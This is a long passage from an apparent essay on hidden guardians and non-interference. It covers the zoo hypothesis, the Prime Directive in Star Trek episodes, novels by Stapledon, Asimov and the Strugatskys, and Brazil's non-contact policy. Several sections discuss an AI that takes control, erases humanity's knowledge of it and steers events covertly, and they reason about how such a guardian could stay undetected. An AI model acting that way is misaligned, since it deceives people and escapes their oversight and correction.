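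Finding an artificial grain in lunar dust would show that someone else had built machines, but not that anyone was watching us. The Moon has been collecting dust for about 4 billion years, so the makers might have died out long before humans existed. The find would be strong evidence against the hypothesis that no other civilization has ever existed in the galaxy, but much weaker evidence against the hypothesis that all the others are dead.

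Pinault and colleagues describe a search for large structures around other stars. It checked about five million stars for waste heat and identified seven candidates, at least one of which is really a background galaxy. Such searches can detect a structure only while it is intact, which might be for just a few thousand years.

### Living worlds without technology

Crawford's other clue would be rich biospheres on many planets with no technology on any of them. Hiding a whole biosphere would be difficult, and he estimates that a planet like the Earth could produce technological species dozens of times in a billion years or more, so the absence of technology would look suspicious.

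Hidden watchers would explain a galaxy with many living worlds and no visible machines, but so would a great filter, Robin Hanson's term for a step between simple matter and lasting civilization that life almost never gets past. If both explanations predict this pattern, finding it leaves the odds between them unchanged. It would mainly count against the view that life itself is rare. Finding almost no living worlds would be more informative about the zoo hypothesis, because there would be few places for watchers to come from.

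Astronomers have begun using the James Webb Space Telescope to study the atmospheres of planets around other stars, but a survey large enough to reveal this pattern will require future instruments. Crawford thinks people may eventually have to send probes to the planets.

Scientists might also already have the evidence and be misreading it. Crawford quotes Stanisław Lem's novel *Fiasco*, in which astrophysicists have so many theories that they can explain any signal without mentioning aliens. He doubts that this accounts for the silence, since some alien activities would be impossible to miss. He is equally doubtful that unidentified objects in the sky are evidence of extraterrestrials, because the only link between them is an assumption.

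### Believing that the sky is fake

So far this section has treated the evidence as weak but genuine. Ball considered aliens who dabble in our affairs to be outside the scope of science because they could tamper with the evidence, and then "the foundations of the edifice of our science crumble".

Ball's conclusion follows only if the guardians interfere with experiments systematically, so that every laboratory gets the same wrong answer. A guardian that kills an infected bat does not affect anyone's measurement of the electron's charge. Even occasional interference with experiments would be tolerable, because scientists already repeat experiments in case equipment fails. If guardians spoiled one experiment in a thousand at random, they would spoil both of two independent attempts only one time in a million.

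A systematically faked sky would undermine the astronomical evidence for believing that it is fake. Suppose an astronomer comes to believe in Baxter's planetarium. She reasons that the Galaxy has billions of old planets, that some should have produced civilizations, and that someone must be hiding them because we see none. But she learned about the planets by looking at the sky. If the sky is a display, she no longer has good reason to think the planets exist, or to find the absence of civilizations strange.

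She could reply that the designers erased only the aliens and left the planets as they are. That would save the argument, but she would need a reason to think the display shows the planets accurately, and she cannot get one from more astronomy.

The physicist Sean Carroll discusses a more extreme version of this problem in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017). A Boltzmann brain is a conscious brain assembled by random motions of matter, complete with false memories. In some cosmological theories, the universe lasts so long that Boltzmann brains with exactly your memories vastly outnumber ordinary people with those memories. Such a theory seems to imply that you are a Boltzmann brain, but if you are, the physics you remember learning also came together by chance, and you have no reason to trust the theory.

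Carroll calls such a theory cognitively unstable, because nobody who accepts it can have good reason to. He concedes that we might still live in such a universe and could never gather evidence against it, since the evidence might be random too. He advises giving the theory a starting probability of zero, or very close to it, and looking for a better theory.

Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, argues that ordinary probability is enough to reject theories in which random brains vastly outnumber ordinary observers. Random brains should mostly have chaotic experiences. If there are a million possible chaotic experiences for every orderly one, an orderly experience like yours is about a million times more likely in a universe without such brains. This argument works well against brains formed by chance, but it does not help against a planetarium, whose designers would make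 everything look orderly.

In *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability* (2025), the philosopher Adam Elga denies that there is any instability. In his example, you swallow a pill from a bottle that you think contains aspirin, then read the label, which says that the bottle contains Labelscramble, a drug that makes people hallucinate random text on pill bottles. If you believe the label, you must also believe that you have taken a drug that makes labels unreliable, so you seem to have no reason to believe it.

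But suppose you were certain beforehand that the bottle was correctly labeled and that only Labelscramble could distort your vision. You could see those words only if you had taken it, so you should conclude that you had. You would be relying on what you knew about how likely that experience was, not on your ability to read labels. If you had instead suspected many equally plausible causes, such as a misprinted label or failing eyes, you should conclude that something is wrong without being confident about what.

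Elga's reasoning shows what could justify belief in a planetarium. If a spacecraft hit a solid wall where every chart showed empty space, the collision would be far more likely under a fake sky than under a real one. The astronomer could then reasonably stop trusting her charts, even though she had used them to recognize that something was wrong. She would also have to consider other explanations, such as an unknown object or a faulty instrument. Without such an anomaly, she would observe the same things under a perfect display as under a real sky, so her observations would give her no reason to change her original odds.

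Light steering is much less vulnerable to the self-undermining argument. Suppose again that a guardian has altered 3 of 1,000 records, and that someone's belief depends on ten of them picked at random. The chance that all ten are genuine is 97 percent. If 900 of the records were false, that chance would be about one in ten billion. Someone who believes in a guardian that occasionally misdirects a courier can still trust almost everything she knows, including the evidence that made her suspect the guardian exists.

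A guardian that alters records would choose the ones that might reveal it, so even light steering could make evidence about the guardian unreliable while leaving the evidence in physics and medicine intact. Someone who believes in such a guardian therefore cannot treat an archive with no trace of it as evidence for or against its existence. Believing in a guardian that only watches undermines no evidence, because that guardian alters nothing.

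### Untestable, false or unreasonable

Critics of the idea of a hidden watcher often conflate the claims that it is untestable, that it is false, and that it is unreasonable to believe.

The first charge, that the idea is unfalsifiable, applies only to some versions. A hypothesis is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be wrong. The zoo hypothesis is falsifiable because a message sent to us from another star would refute it, although a defender could say that the zoo had existed until then. But no observation could rule out a single protector that hides perfectly and never acts. Ball himself said that calling a hypothesis unscientific "is very different from saying that it's wrong".

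A protector that acts is easier to test if someone says when it would act. The claim that a guardian prevents every epidemic that would kill ten million people is false, because the 1918 influenza killed more than that. Someone could reply that the guardian intervenes only to prevent human extinction. No historical record could refute that version, because nobody would be left to record a failure. For the same reason, our survival so far is poor evidence for it.

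Whether it is reasonable to believe in a hidden protector depends on the believer's evidence and on how likely the idea was to begin with. The self-undermining argument addresses this question, as does Carroll's advice about how much confidence to place in a theory. *Realism about the external world* (2026) calls Carroll's argument a useful tool for ruling out cosmological models that fit every observation. But such a universe could still exist even if we decline to believe in it.

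None of these charges rules out a hidden protector. Suppose the guardian did kill the infected bat in its cave, and a woman in the market town believes this because she dreamed it. Nobody can test her belief, since no one was studying the bat. Her belief is also unreasonable, because she could have had the same dream if the bat had died of old age. Her neighbor, who rejects the belief because a dream is no evidence of anything, reasons better than she does but is wrong about how the bat died.

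## Fictional rules against interference

Even a guardian that could hide perfectly would need a policy on when to act. Science-fiction writers have been inventing such policies since at least the 1930s, and their stories are useful for testing whether a policy is coherent. For example, a writer can expose a real conflict in the rule "stay hidden and never interfere" by inventing a case in which someone can obey one half only by breaking the other.

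Stories can't show how likely an outcome is, because the writer chooses it. In the *Star Trek* episode "Symbiosis" (1988), Captain Jean-Luc Picard defends the Prime Directive by saying history has repeatedly proved that interfering with less developed civilizations ends in disaster. But screenwriters invented most of the history he refers to. A weekly television series also needs crises, and a planet that did well when left alone would make a dull episode, so viewers mostly see cases where the rule is hard to keep.

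### Stapledon's hidden worlds

The British writer Olaf Stapledon described hidden guardians in his novel *Star Maker* (1937), 36 years before Ball's paper. The guardians, whom he calls the Symbiotics, are a partnership of two species, which SF Encyclopedia's *Stapledon, Olaf* describes as artistic, mystical "ichthyoids" and dexterous, practical "arachnoids". They control a cluster of stars on the outskirts of the galaxy, where some planets have native peoples at humanity's stage or earlier. The Symbiotics travel among these planets and mine their uninhabited neighbors, but take great care that the natives never find out.

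The Symbiotics hide because they think that younger peoples who knew about them would lose their independence of mind. Restraint alone would not be enough, since the knowledge itself would do the harm. For the same reason, they wait to introduce themselves until a people has built a united, peaceful world and begun to explore nearby planets. By then, the news delights the younger people instead of disheartening and frightening them, and they join the older society as equals.

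In certain crises, the Symbiotics also intervene, secretly using telepathy to help a people face its difficulties with more vigor. A world in the position of twentieth-century humanity then moves on to unity with seemingly natural ease. This covert steering fits badly with their reason for hiding, because a people that got through its worst crisis with outside help has less independence of mind than it believes. Stapledon could reply that extra vigor, like a good night's sleep, leaves people's decisions to them, but unlike sleep, this vigor comes from beings who prefer a particular outcome.

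Other peoples in the cluster get no help. The Symbiotics have judged them harmless but incapable of progress, and preserve them for scientific interest, as humans preserve wild animals in national parks. For ages, their civilizations repeatedly rise, fight the same wars and collapse. If the Symbiotics wrongly judge a people incapable of progress, that people can't appeal, because it doesn't know it has been judged.

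Elsewhere in the novel, fanatical empires are conquering the galaxy, and their victims beg several highly advanced worlds for help. These worlds could win the war, but they refuse to fight because they believe that organizing for it would destroy the best in them, not because of what intervention would do to the people they might save. Three of them let the empires annihilate them rather than resist.

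### What the Prime Directive forbids

*Star Trek* characters first mentioned the Prime Directive in 1967 and spelled it out in "Bread and Circuses", broadcast in March 1968. Before visiting a planet that resembles ancient Rome with television, Captain James Kirk and his officers remind one another of the rule's terms, which include "no identification of self or mission" and "no interference with the social development of said planet". *Star Trek The Original Series Rewatch Bread and Circuses* (2016) confirms in its summary that the rule bars both interference and disclosure.

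The episode also shows that whether an act breaks the directive depends on how "interference" is defined. The local rulers capture Kirk and two of his officers and prepare to execute him on television. His engineer, in orbit, secretly blacks out the city, and the landing party survives. Kirk commends the engineer for obeying the directive, on the grounds that the blackout saved lives without interfering with the society. By that standard, a guardian that killed an infected bat in its cave might say that it had never interfered with anyone, even if ten million people lived who would otherwise have died and their society developed differently as a result.

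Memory Alpha, an online encyclopedia written by *Star Trek* fans, reproduces a longer version of the rule that appeared on screen in 2021. If a society already knows about other worlds, visitors no longer have to hide, but they still may not interfere with its social development. Officers of Starfleet, the fleet that the rule governs, swear to uphold it even if they must die to do so. In practice, captains have wide discretion. Memory Alpha lists cases in which they considered an exception justified, for example because a people had sent a general distress call or other outsiders had interfered first.

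### Four hard cases

In "A Private Little War" (1968), Kirk returns to a planet that he had recommended leaving alone thirteen years earlier. He finds villagers attacking the neighboring hill people with rifles that the Klingons, a hostile empire, have secretly supplied. If he leaves, the Klingons' interference will decide who wins. According to Reactor's *Star Trek The Original Series A Private Little War* (2016), he shows the hill people how to use a captured rifle and tells the appalled ship's doctor that he only wants to give them equal weapons. Memory Alpha quotes him calling this the "dirtiest game of them all", but he sees no other way for both peoples to survive. By the end, the hill people's leader, who had refused to kill, is demanding more guns to avenge his wife. Kirk asks for a hundred rifles and bitterly calls them serpents for the Garden of Eden. SlashFilm's *One Of The Weirdest,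 Most Controversial Star Trek Episodes* argues that he then changes his mind and leaves without handing them over, but acknowledges that others disagree. Twenty years later, "Too Short a Season" showed the result of the same policy more clearly. An officer who had armed both sides of a conflict equally, hoping for a stalemate, learns that the war lasted forty years.

In "Who Watches the Watchers" (1989), anthropologists observe the Mintakans from a post disguised as a rock face, as good zookeepers would. The Mintakans gave up belief in the supernatural long ago. When the post's power supply fails, the disguise disappears, and a Mintakan who sees inside is badly hurt. The ship's doctor takes him aboard and heals him but fails to erase his memory, and he goes home and tells everyone that he has met a god called Picard. The chief anthropologist advises Picard, the ship's captain, to play the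 part and issue some wise commandments, since a religion is forming anyway and could turn violent. Picard refuses to undo what the Mintakans achieved by their own reasoning. He brings their leader aboard, shows her a dying woman whom his doctors cannot save, and explains that his people are mortal and merely have better tools. One believer is convinced only after he shoots Picard with an arrow and sees him bleed. The anthropologists then dismantle the post and leave. Picard has to break the rule against disclosure to undo the interference, because keeping the secret would leave the Mintakans with a false god.

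In "Pen Pals" (1989), Data, an android officer, answers a radio message from a child who is asking whether anybody is out there. Geological forces are about to tear her planet apart. The officers argue over whether they may save it, and Picard at first orders Data to break off contact. Then he hears the child's frightened voice and decides that her call has become a plea they can't ignore. The crew stabilizes the planet from orbit, and the ship's doctor erases the child's memory of Data. Her people survive without learning that anyone rescued them. In *Star Trek's 'Prime Directive' is stupid*, Dvorsky (2007) notes that the directive forbids even well-intentioned changes that remain completely secret, so this rescue broke the rule against interference. The crew kept to the rule against disclosure only by interfering again, with the child's memory.

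"Homeward" (1994) opens on a planet that is losing its atmosphere. Picard refuses to rescue anyone, and according to one line of dialogue, Starfleet has let sixty peoples die out under the same rule. But Nikolai Rozhenko, an observer living among the villagers, secretly moves one village onto the ship as the planet dies. He puts the villagers in a simulation of their own landscape and tells them they are on a journey to a new home. The crew has to go along with this, and gradually changes the scenery to match the planet where the villagers will settle. The simulation keeps breaking down, and Vorin, who records the village's history, wanders through an open door into the ship's corridors. The doctor cannot erase his memory. Vorin doesn't want to live among strangers, and he can't see how to go home and keep quiet about what he knows, so he kills himself. The other villagers reach their new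 planet believing they walked there, and their survival depends on this false history, which Vorin would have had to write down.

### The Earth as a control group

Interference is the exception in *Star Trek* but routine in the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks's stories about the Culture, a rich interstellar society that meddles with others because it believes it can improve them. In "The State of the Art", a Culture ship secretly visits the Earth in 1977. One of the crew, Diziet Sma, wants the Culture to reveal itself and end the poverty and danger of nuclear war she has seen. The ship's controlling intelligence decides against it. According to a post about the zoo hypothesis on the astronomy blog Explaining Science, the Culture leaves without revealing itself so that it can watch the Earth develop like the control group in an experiment.

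The reason has some merit, because if the Culture intervenes everywhere, it can't see what happens without its interventions and so can't know whether they do any good. Leaving Earth alone would help it treat other worlds better, but the people of Earth would go without help for the benefit of those worlds. Patients in the control group of a drug trial have normally agreed to take part, and doctors are supposed to stop the trial once the drug has clearly worked. Nobody asked the people of Earth, and Sma thinks the Culture already knows enough to help them.

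One planet would also be a poor control group. If the Earth destroyed itself, the Culture couldn't tell whether worlds left alone usually do so or whether this one was unlucky. To find out, it would have to leave many more worlds alone.

### Reasons for staying out

Uncertainty about the consequences is the most common argument for the rule. The usual example is "Patterns of Force" (1968), in which a historian tries to help a backward planet by giving it the efficiency of a fascist state without the cruelty, and the state turns genocidal. Varoufakis (2021), in *Star Trek versus Imperialist Doctrine*, cites the episode after arguing that the directive was a deliberate criticism of American foreign policy during the Vietnam War. Greater intelligence may not remove the problem. In *Star Maker*, one of the advanced worlds that refuse to fight welcomes its invaders and secretly uses hypnosis to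 break up their collective mind, hoping they will become better people as individuals. The invaders turn out to be beyond its help and die out after ages of tribal quarrels.

Still, uncertainty counts against interference only if doing nothing is safer. The guardian in the market town doesn't know what will follow in later centuries, whether it prevents the epidemic or lets ten million people die. If it can't tell which would be worse in the long run, the deaths it can foresee are the best information it has.

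A second argument appeals to self-determination. In *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that, as a general rule, a free country should not help people abroad overthrow their own rulers. Outsiders can seldom be confident that the result will be good for the people they are helping. He thought the only real test of a people's readiness for free government is whether enough of them will "brave labour and danger for their liberation". If foreigners win their freedom for them, some general or faction will soon take it away. The struggle also does people good, because they become attached to what they have fought for.

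Mill made exceptions. Neighboring countries could demand an end to a civil war that neither side was likely to win soon. They could also help a people whose oppressors had foreign support, because "intervention to enforce non-intervention is always rightful, always moral, if not always prudent". His example was Hungary, which seemed likely to win its independence from Austria in 1849 until Russia sent an army to help the Austrians. Mill thought Britain should have announced that if Russia helped Austria, Britain would help Hungary. Kirk has much the same justification for arming the hill people, although Mill would presumably have wanted him to warn the Klingons first.

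Mill's argument covers less than the Prime Directive. It concerns political freedom, which people may have to win for themselves in order to keep, so it gives no reason to let them die of a virus. Mill also thought that the stronger country could openly give rebels the moral support of its opinion, which a Starfleet crew could not do without revealing that it existed.

Mill also applied his principle only to what he called civilized peoples. In a passage of the essay that is also available separately as *On the Treatment of Barbarous Nations*, he excluded those he called barbarous because they could not be relied on to follow the rules in return, and because they were still at a stage when foreign conquest was likely to benefit them. In his view, they had no rights as nations except to whatever treatment would soonest make them fit to become nations, although the ordinary moral rules between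 individuals still applied. Mill was not a neutral judge, since he had spent 35 years working for the East India Company, which ruled much of India.

The Prime Directive reverses Mill's distinction by giving the strictest protection to the peoples he left out. Matamoros Pineda (2026), in *To Boldly Imagine New Legal Worlds*, objects that Starfleet alone decides which peoples those are, mainly by looking at their technology, and so claims the same kind of authority over others that colonial powers did. Peoples in *Star Trek* can at least dispute their classification once they have met Starfleet, which people with a concealed guardian can't do while the guardian stays hidden.

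Asking them is difficult too, because it reveals the secret. In "First Contact" (1991), Picard compromises by revealing himself only to a planet's leader and a few others shortly before the planet's first faster-than-light flight. The leader decides that his people are not ready, asks the visitors to leave, and delays the flight. The visitors respect his decision, but the rest of the planet never learns that there was a choice.

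The third argument is that powerful people should distrust their own motives. In "The Omega Glory" (1968), a captain takes sides in a planet's war because he believes the planet holds the secret of a much longer human life and wants to protect the side that can help him get it. He tells himself that all humanity will benefit. Tyktor (2014), in *Interference by Default*, describes the directive as a way of disavowing humanity's history of exploitation. In "Pen Pals", Picard adds that the directive protects Starfleet's own officers from letting their emotions overwhelm their judgment.

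People can also have bad motives for not interfering. The Federation, the union of planets that Starfleet serves, doesn't stop the Cardassians, another spacefaring power, from occupying the planet Bajor. *Star Trek Discovery's General Order One Is Likely Evolving* (2019) suggests that the Federation just wants to avoid a war, and that the directive gives it a principled excuse. A guardian that found humans tiresome could use the same excuse, and even believe it.

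### Letting a people die out

The main criticism of the directive is that a rule meant to protect societies becomes a reason to let them die. None of the three arguments for it works well when a society faces extinction. If a people dies out, it has no future development for a rescuer to distort and no self-determination to respect. Even if nine in ten rescued societies later collapsed because of the rescue, a people facing certain extinction would still have a one-in-ten chance of doing well. Rescue would therefore be the better choice unless a later collapse was worse than extinction.

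"Dear Doctor" (2002) is set before Starfleet has a Prime Directive. The Valakians, who are dying of a genetic disease, ask a human ship for help. They already know about other worlds, so there is no secret to keep. The ship's doctor finds a cure, but he and Captain Jonathan Archer decide to withhold it. The Valakians share their planet with the Menk, who seem to be growing more intelligent, and the doctor argues that a cure would interfere with evolution. Archer says he did not come into space to play God, gives the Valakians medicine to ease their symptoms, and leaves.

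The doctor treats the course of nature as if it were a plan that people had a duty to respect. Humans wiped out smallpox without thinking they had wronged anyone. The Menk are a better reason to hesitate, since saving the Valakians might keep the Menk subordinate. But Archer could have given the Valakians the cure and argued for better treatment of the Menk, who already lived under them.

Many defenders of the directive accept that it needs exceptions. Decker (2015), in *Going Where No One Has Gone Before, Gingerly?*, reports that the ethicist Janet Stemwedel considered autonomy and consequences and found the rule valuable as long as its enforcement allows exceptions. Varoufakis thinks the show's writers always knew this. Peltz (2003), in the law review article *On a Wagon Train to Afghanistan*, treats the directive as an aspiration rather than a law and says that its violation is "inherent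 in its nature". He thinks respect for a culture's autonomy has to be weighed against the fact that cultures change each other when they meet.

A stricter defender can answer that one exception leads to others. In "Pen Pals", Picard asks his officers whether they would also step in if the threat were an epidemic, then a war, then an oppressive government. An exception for extinction alone is hard to justify, even though it looks like a clear place to stop. If a guardian may save a people's last thousand members, it needs a reason for not saving ten million people from a virus that will leave the rest of humanity alive. That reason can't be the value of the lives, which would favor saving the ten million.

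Rescuers may also have to intervene again. In "Whistlespeak" (2024), visitors have secretly saved a people from drought by building five weather towers disguised as mountains. Four have since failed. The people don't know that the last one is a machine in need of repair, so they worship it and make human sacrifices to bring rain. An officer finally breaks the directive to stop a sacrifice and explain how to maintain the tower. The original rescue was worth making, because the people would otherwise have died out, but hiding it left them unable to maintain the machine that kept them alive.

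A flat rule against interference makes most sense for people who are likely to misjudge when to break it. Starfleet has many captains, some of them rash, and a ban might prevent enough bad interventions to justify the lives lost by obeying it. A single guardian with accurate foresight would have less need for such a rule. It would also be less restrained, because it may have nobody to answer to, whereas a Starfleet captain who makes an exception has to record the reasons and justify them to Starfleet.

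## Fictional and speculative guardians that steer in secret

In other stories, interfering is the hidden power's whole purpose, and the writer has to explain why it doesn't interfere openly.

### Machines that manage the economy

In Isaac Asimov's short story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), computers called the Machines manage the economy of a peaceful future Earth. People know about the Machines and follow their advice, but believe that humans are still in charge. Then small things go wrong: a steel company produces too much steel, a canal in Mexico falls two months behind schedule, and output drops at a mercury mine in Spain. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, learns that several of the executives involved belong to a society that opposes the Machines. He concludes that they are trying to discredit the Machines by ignoring their instructions, and he plans to outlaw the society.

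Susan Calvin, an expert on robot psychology, thinks he has it backward. The Machines know which executives tend to disobey, and adjust their instructions so that disobeying still produces the result they want. They want the society's members to lose their posts, because the members threaten the Machines and humanity would suffer if the Machines were gone. They do as little harm as possible, so a man who loses his factory gets another job. Their basic law is almost the reverse of the Prime Directive, because it forbids them to let humanity come to harm through inaction.

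Calvin thinks the Machines hide what they are doing because knowing would hurt people's pride and make them unhappy. People might also fight a beneficial change just because it was unfamiliar. Her main clue is that when Byerley asked a Machine about the errors, it replied that the matter "admits of no explanation", which she takes as a refusal to explain. A dull false explanation would have hidden more, especially since executives who ignore good advice can be expected to do badly anyway. The events fit both Byerley's theory and hers, and she admits she is guessing. If she is right, her discovery changes very little, because the Machines control the economy and nobody can stop them.

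### A plan that depends on ignorance

In Asimov's *Foundation* stories, the mathematician Hari Seldon foresees the fall of a galactic empire and makes a thousand-year plan for a better one to replace it. He uses psychohistory, a science that predicts the behavior of very large groups. Its predictions fail if many people learn the details of the plan, because they would act differently. A secret group of psychologists, the Second Foundation, guards the plan and corrects it by altering people's emotions.

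In the novel *Second Foundation* (1953), a student says that secrecy keeps the plan's predictions accurate. His teacher calls this answer incomplete, explaining that the plan will eventually make psychologists the ruling class and that people would fight it if they knew.

By then the First Foundation, the society that is supposed to build the new empire, knows about the psychologists, because they had to reveal themselves to stop a conqueror. The student works out that most people there have stopped trying so hard because they expect to be rescued, that a few have become hostile, and that scientists who used to care only about the physical world have begun to study the mind. The psychologists put the plan's chance of success at 21.4 percent.

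One of those scientists finds evidence of tampering by comparing brain-wave records. Among officials, business leaders and intellectuals, almost one record in a thousand has an unnaturally flat stretch. The psychologists respond by faking their own destruction. Fifty of them let themselves be caught, knowing they face death or life in prison, and the First Foundation believes it has caught them all. The false clue to their location comes from a fourteen-year-old girl, Arcadia Darell. Her father tests her brain for tampering and finds none, because the test detects only the removal of an existing feeling and the psychologists altered Arcadia as a newborn, before she had any such feelings. Exposure nearly ruins the plan, and the psychologists take about fifteen years to make people ignorant again.

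### Meddlers who suspect meddling

In *Hard to Be a God* (1964), by the Soviet writers Arkady and Boris Strugatsky, observers from a future Earth live in disguise on a planet whose people are at a medieval stage. They may help in small ways but must not kill or take power, because they believe the society has to develop through its own history. One of them, Anton, poses as a nobleman called Rumata and smuggles scholars to safety while the minister Don Reba persecutes anyone with an education.

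Anton asks a physician he has rescued what the man would ask of a god. The physician suggests giving everyone plenty of food and shelter, and Anton answers that the strong would take it from the weak. If the god punished the strong, Anton says, others would take their place, and if he made people love work and knowledge, he would replace humanity with something else. The physician finally asks the god to leave people alone, and Anton says he pities them too much to do that.

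Don Reba discovers through ordinary detective work that Anton is an impostor. The real Rumata died years ago, and Anton's gold is purer than anyone on the planet could make it. But Reba knows nothing of other worlds and assumes that Anton's power is demonic, so he doesn't learn who Anton really is. The policy fails because of Anton's love for a woman, not because of Reba's discovery. When soldiers kill her, Anton kills his way across the city to Reba before his colleagues take him home. An observer who lives among people for years becomes attached to some of them, which a machine watching from a distance might avoid.

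In *The Time Wanderers* (1985), Earth has many agents, called Progressors, who secretly speed up the development of other societies. Toivo Glumov, a former Progressor, suspects that an ancient alien civilization is doing the same to Earth, so he looks for the kinds of events he would once have arranged himself. He finds strange incidents that terrify most of the people present but leave a few unafraid, as if someone were testing them. The testers are a tiny minority who were born human but have developed far beyond other people, and they are searching for others with the same potential. After the secret comes out, most of them leave Earth. Glumov, who hated the idea of being steered, discovers that he has the potential too and eventually leaves as well.

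Glumov's experience as a Progressor helps him recognize covert steering, but it also leads him to the wrong culprit. A population that learns to influence others in secret may also get better at noticing when others do the same to it.

### Tegmark's protector god

In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) presents his protector god as an improvement on the gatekeeper, which would not stop humans from going extinct. The protector god wants people to be happy and thinks they need meaning and purpose as well as food and safety, so it leaves most decisions to them. It might give Hitler a stroke in the 1930s once it understood his intentions, prevent an accidental nuclear war in a way that people attribute to luck, or give someone the idea for a useful invention while they sleep.

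A concealed guardian could arise if the people who built an AI gave it control and the AI later erased everyone's knowledge of it. It could hide more easily as its technology improved.

Tegmark raises several objections himself. Some religious people might dislike an AI that tries to outdo their god, or that interferes with a divine plan in which humans should do good by their own choice. The AI would also have to let some preventable suffering happen, because preventing all of it would make its existence too obvious. He compares this to the film *The Imitation Game*, in which British codebreakers learn of German submarine attacks in advance but stop only some, so the Germans won't realize their code is broken. The AI's justification would be that people are happier overall if they feel free.

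He also objects that people would have much worse technology than the AI could give them. It could share only what humans could understand and reinvent from hints, and it might hold back their progress to keep its own lead. Dhillon's 2025 thought experiment suggests a partial solution. A machine that disguises its projects as human ones could let people use what it builds, if they could believe they had built it themselves. A cure for cancer might pass as human work, but a cure for aging that arrived next week probably wouldn't.

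### Whether the reasons for hiding hold up

These works suggest four benefits of hiding influence, none of them guaranteed: predictions stay accurate, nobody resists, people keep making an effort, and they feel in control of their lives.

A published prediction can still be accurate if it accounts for how people will react to it. Suppose that when a traffic service announces that x percent of drivers will take the bridge tomorrow, 80 − 0.6x percent actually do, because some switch to the tunnel. If the service announces 80 percent, only 32 percent take the bridge, but if it announces 50 percent, exactly 50 percent do. Asimov's Machines make a similar correction when they allow for disobedience. A plan requires secrecy only when it needs people to do something they would refuse to do if they understood it. Such a plan becomes weaker as people learn more about their own behavior. Seldon's plan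 also can't stay secret forever, because it is supposed to prepare humanity to accept rule by psychologists, and people can't knowingly accept rulers they have never heard of.

A guardian that people could defeat has the most reason to avoid resistance, but it also has the most to lose if they find it. People who discover that it has secretly managed them for decades will probably be angrier than if it had asked permission at the start. A guardian as powerful as the Machines has little to fear from resistance, so it needs a different reason to hide.

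People can't knowingly rely on a hidden guardian, but they can still come to rely on the results of its work. If the guardian of the market town stops every epidemic before it begins, officials will notice that epidemics never happen and may close their laboratories. To prevent this, the guardian has to let some epidemics happen or give help that works only if people do their part, like the misfiled sample, which is useless unless the virologist spends months developing a vaccine.

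The feeling of being in control is the most fragile of the four, since suspicion alone can damage it. In *Second Foundation*, Arcadia's father says he once stopped looking for evidence of tampering because he didn't want to learn that people were not their own masters. He had actually continued in secret, but the excuse was believable. Tegmark's AI hides only well enough that many people doubt it exists. Others presumably believe in it, and they may feel that their choices don't matter or take risks because they expect a rescue. A guardian that wants everyone to feel in control would have to hide better than Tegmark's AI does.

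### A suspicious run of luck

Even if nobody catches a guardian in the act, people might notice that disasters keep failing to happen. Suppose virologists record outbreaks that could each grow into an epidemic killing ten million people. If the outbreaks are independent and there is no guardian, the chance that all of them die out harmlessly is

(1 − p)^n

where n is the number of outbreaks and p is the chance that any one of them becomes an epidemic.

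| Outbreaks | 5% risk each | 20% risk each | 50% risk each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 33% | 3% |
| 20 | 36% | 1.2% | 1 in a million |
| 50 | 8% | 1 in 70,000 | practically zero |

A few narrow escapes don't show that a guardian intervened. If the Cold War included five incidents that each had a 20 percent chance of starting a nuclear war, the world had about a one in three chance of avoiding war by luck. But if a guardian stopped 50 outbreaks that each had a 20 percent chance of becoming an epidemic, the record would look very strange, because the chance of avoiding all 50 epidemics by luck is about 1 in 70,000.

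People would still be unlikely to conclude that a guardian was responsible. Suppose they initially think there is a one in a million chance that a guardian stops every outbreak, and a 10 percent chance that the virologists are badly wrong and the real risk is 1 percent per outbreak. If the virologists are wrong, there is a 61 percent chance that all 50 outbreaks die out harmlessly. After 50 harmless outbreaks, people should be almost certain that the virologists exaggerated the risk, while the probability of a guardian rises only to about one in 60,000.

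That protects the guardian's secret but teaches people that a dangerous virus is safe. It also works only while the virologists could plausibly be wrong. If laboratory tests showed exactly how easily each virus spread and how often it killed, people would have to look for another explanation.

The guardian could make its record more believable by letting some epidemics happen. About ten of the 50 outbreaks would normally become epidemics. If the guardian wants at least a 10% probability that chance alone would produce as few epidemics or fewer, it has to allow six. It would save 40 million people and let 60 million die to protect its secret, which suggests how serious Tegmark's objection about preventable suffering could be.

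Fewer people would die if the guardian gave each rescue an ordinary explanation. During the Second World War, the Allies sometimes sent a reconnaissance plane over a convoy that codebreakers had already located, so that the enemy would think the plane had found it. A guardian could similarly arrange for a doctor to notice an outbreak early. But if doctors always noticed in time, their success would look suspicious too.

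Asimov used this problem in a later novel, *Foundation's Edge* (1982). More than a century after the psychologists faked their destruction, a politician decides they must still exist because Seldon's plan is working too well. One of the psychologists notices that the plan is working better than even their own corrections can explain, and concludes that somebody else is secretly steering events.

A pattern of interference may not have anyone behind it, though. In the Strugatskys' *Definitely Maybe* (1977), bizarre events keep interrupting several Soviet scientists who are close to important discoveries. They suspect aliens, but one of them proposes that the universe naturally resists discoveries that would eventually upset it. Most of them give up their work, whichever explanation is true.

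A guardian can avoid leaving a record of lucky escapes by acting before anyone sees a threat. If it kills an infected bat in a cave, virologists never have an outbreak to record. If Hitler had died of a stroke in the early 1930s, historians would have recorded the early death of a German politician, and nobody would have known that humanity had escaped the Second World War.

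## What real policies of non-contact have done

Brazil and India both keep outsiders away from certain peoples who live in isolation within their borders. Ball pointed to such practices when he compared the Earth to a wilderness area, and they are closer to his zoo than anything else governments have tried with human beings. Unlike the fictional captains of *Star Trek*, the officials responsible have left a historical record.

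### Brazil's change of policy

For decades the Brazilian government sent expeditions, called attraction fronts, to contact isolated peoples so that builders could put highways and dams on their land. Sydney Possuelo led expeditions for Funai, the government's agency for Indigenous affairs. In Mongabay's *Q&A with Sydney Possuelo, the most prominent specialist in isolated Indigenous peoples* (2023), he describes one that went badly despite the equipment he had brought. His search parties found several people dead, including a woman whose daughter, aged five or six, lay on top of her trying to nurse. Possuelo then proposed that Funai locate isolated peoples, mark out their land without contacting them, and guard it.

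In 1987 Funai changed its policy to contact a group only if the group was at risk, according to the online encyclopedia Indigenous Peoples in Brazil. It replaced the attraction fronts with protection fronts, which monitor threats around a group's territory. Scientific American called this a "prime directive" in 2007, though Brazil's rule has a written exception for peoples in danger, whereas Picard had to improvise one in Star Trek.

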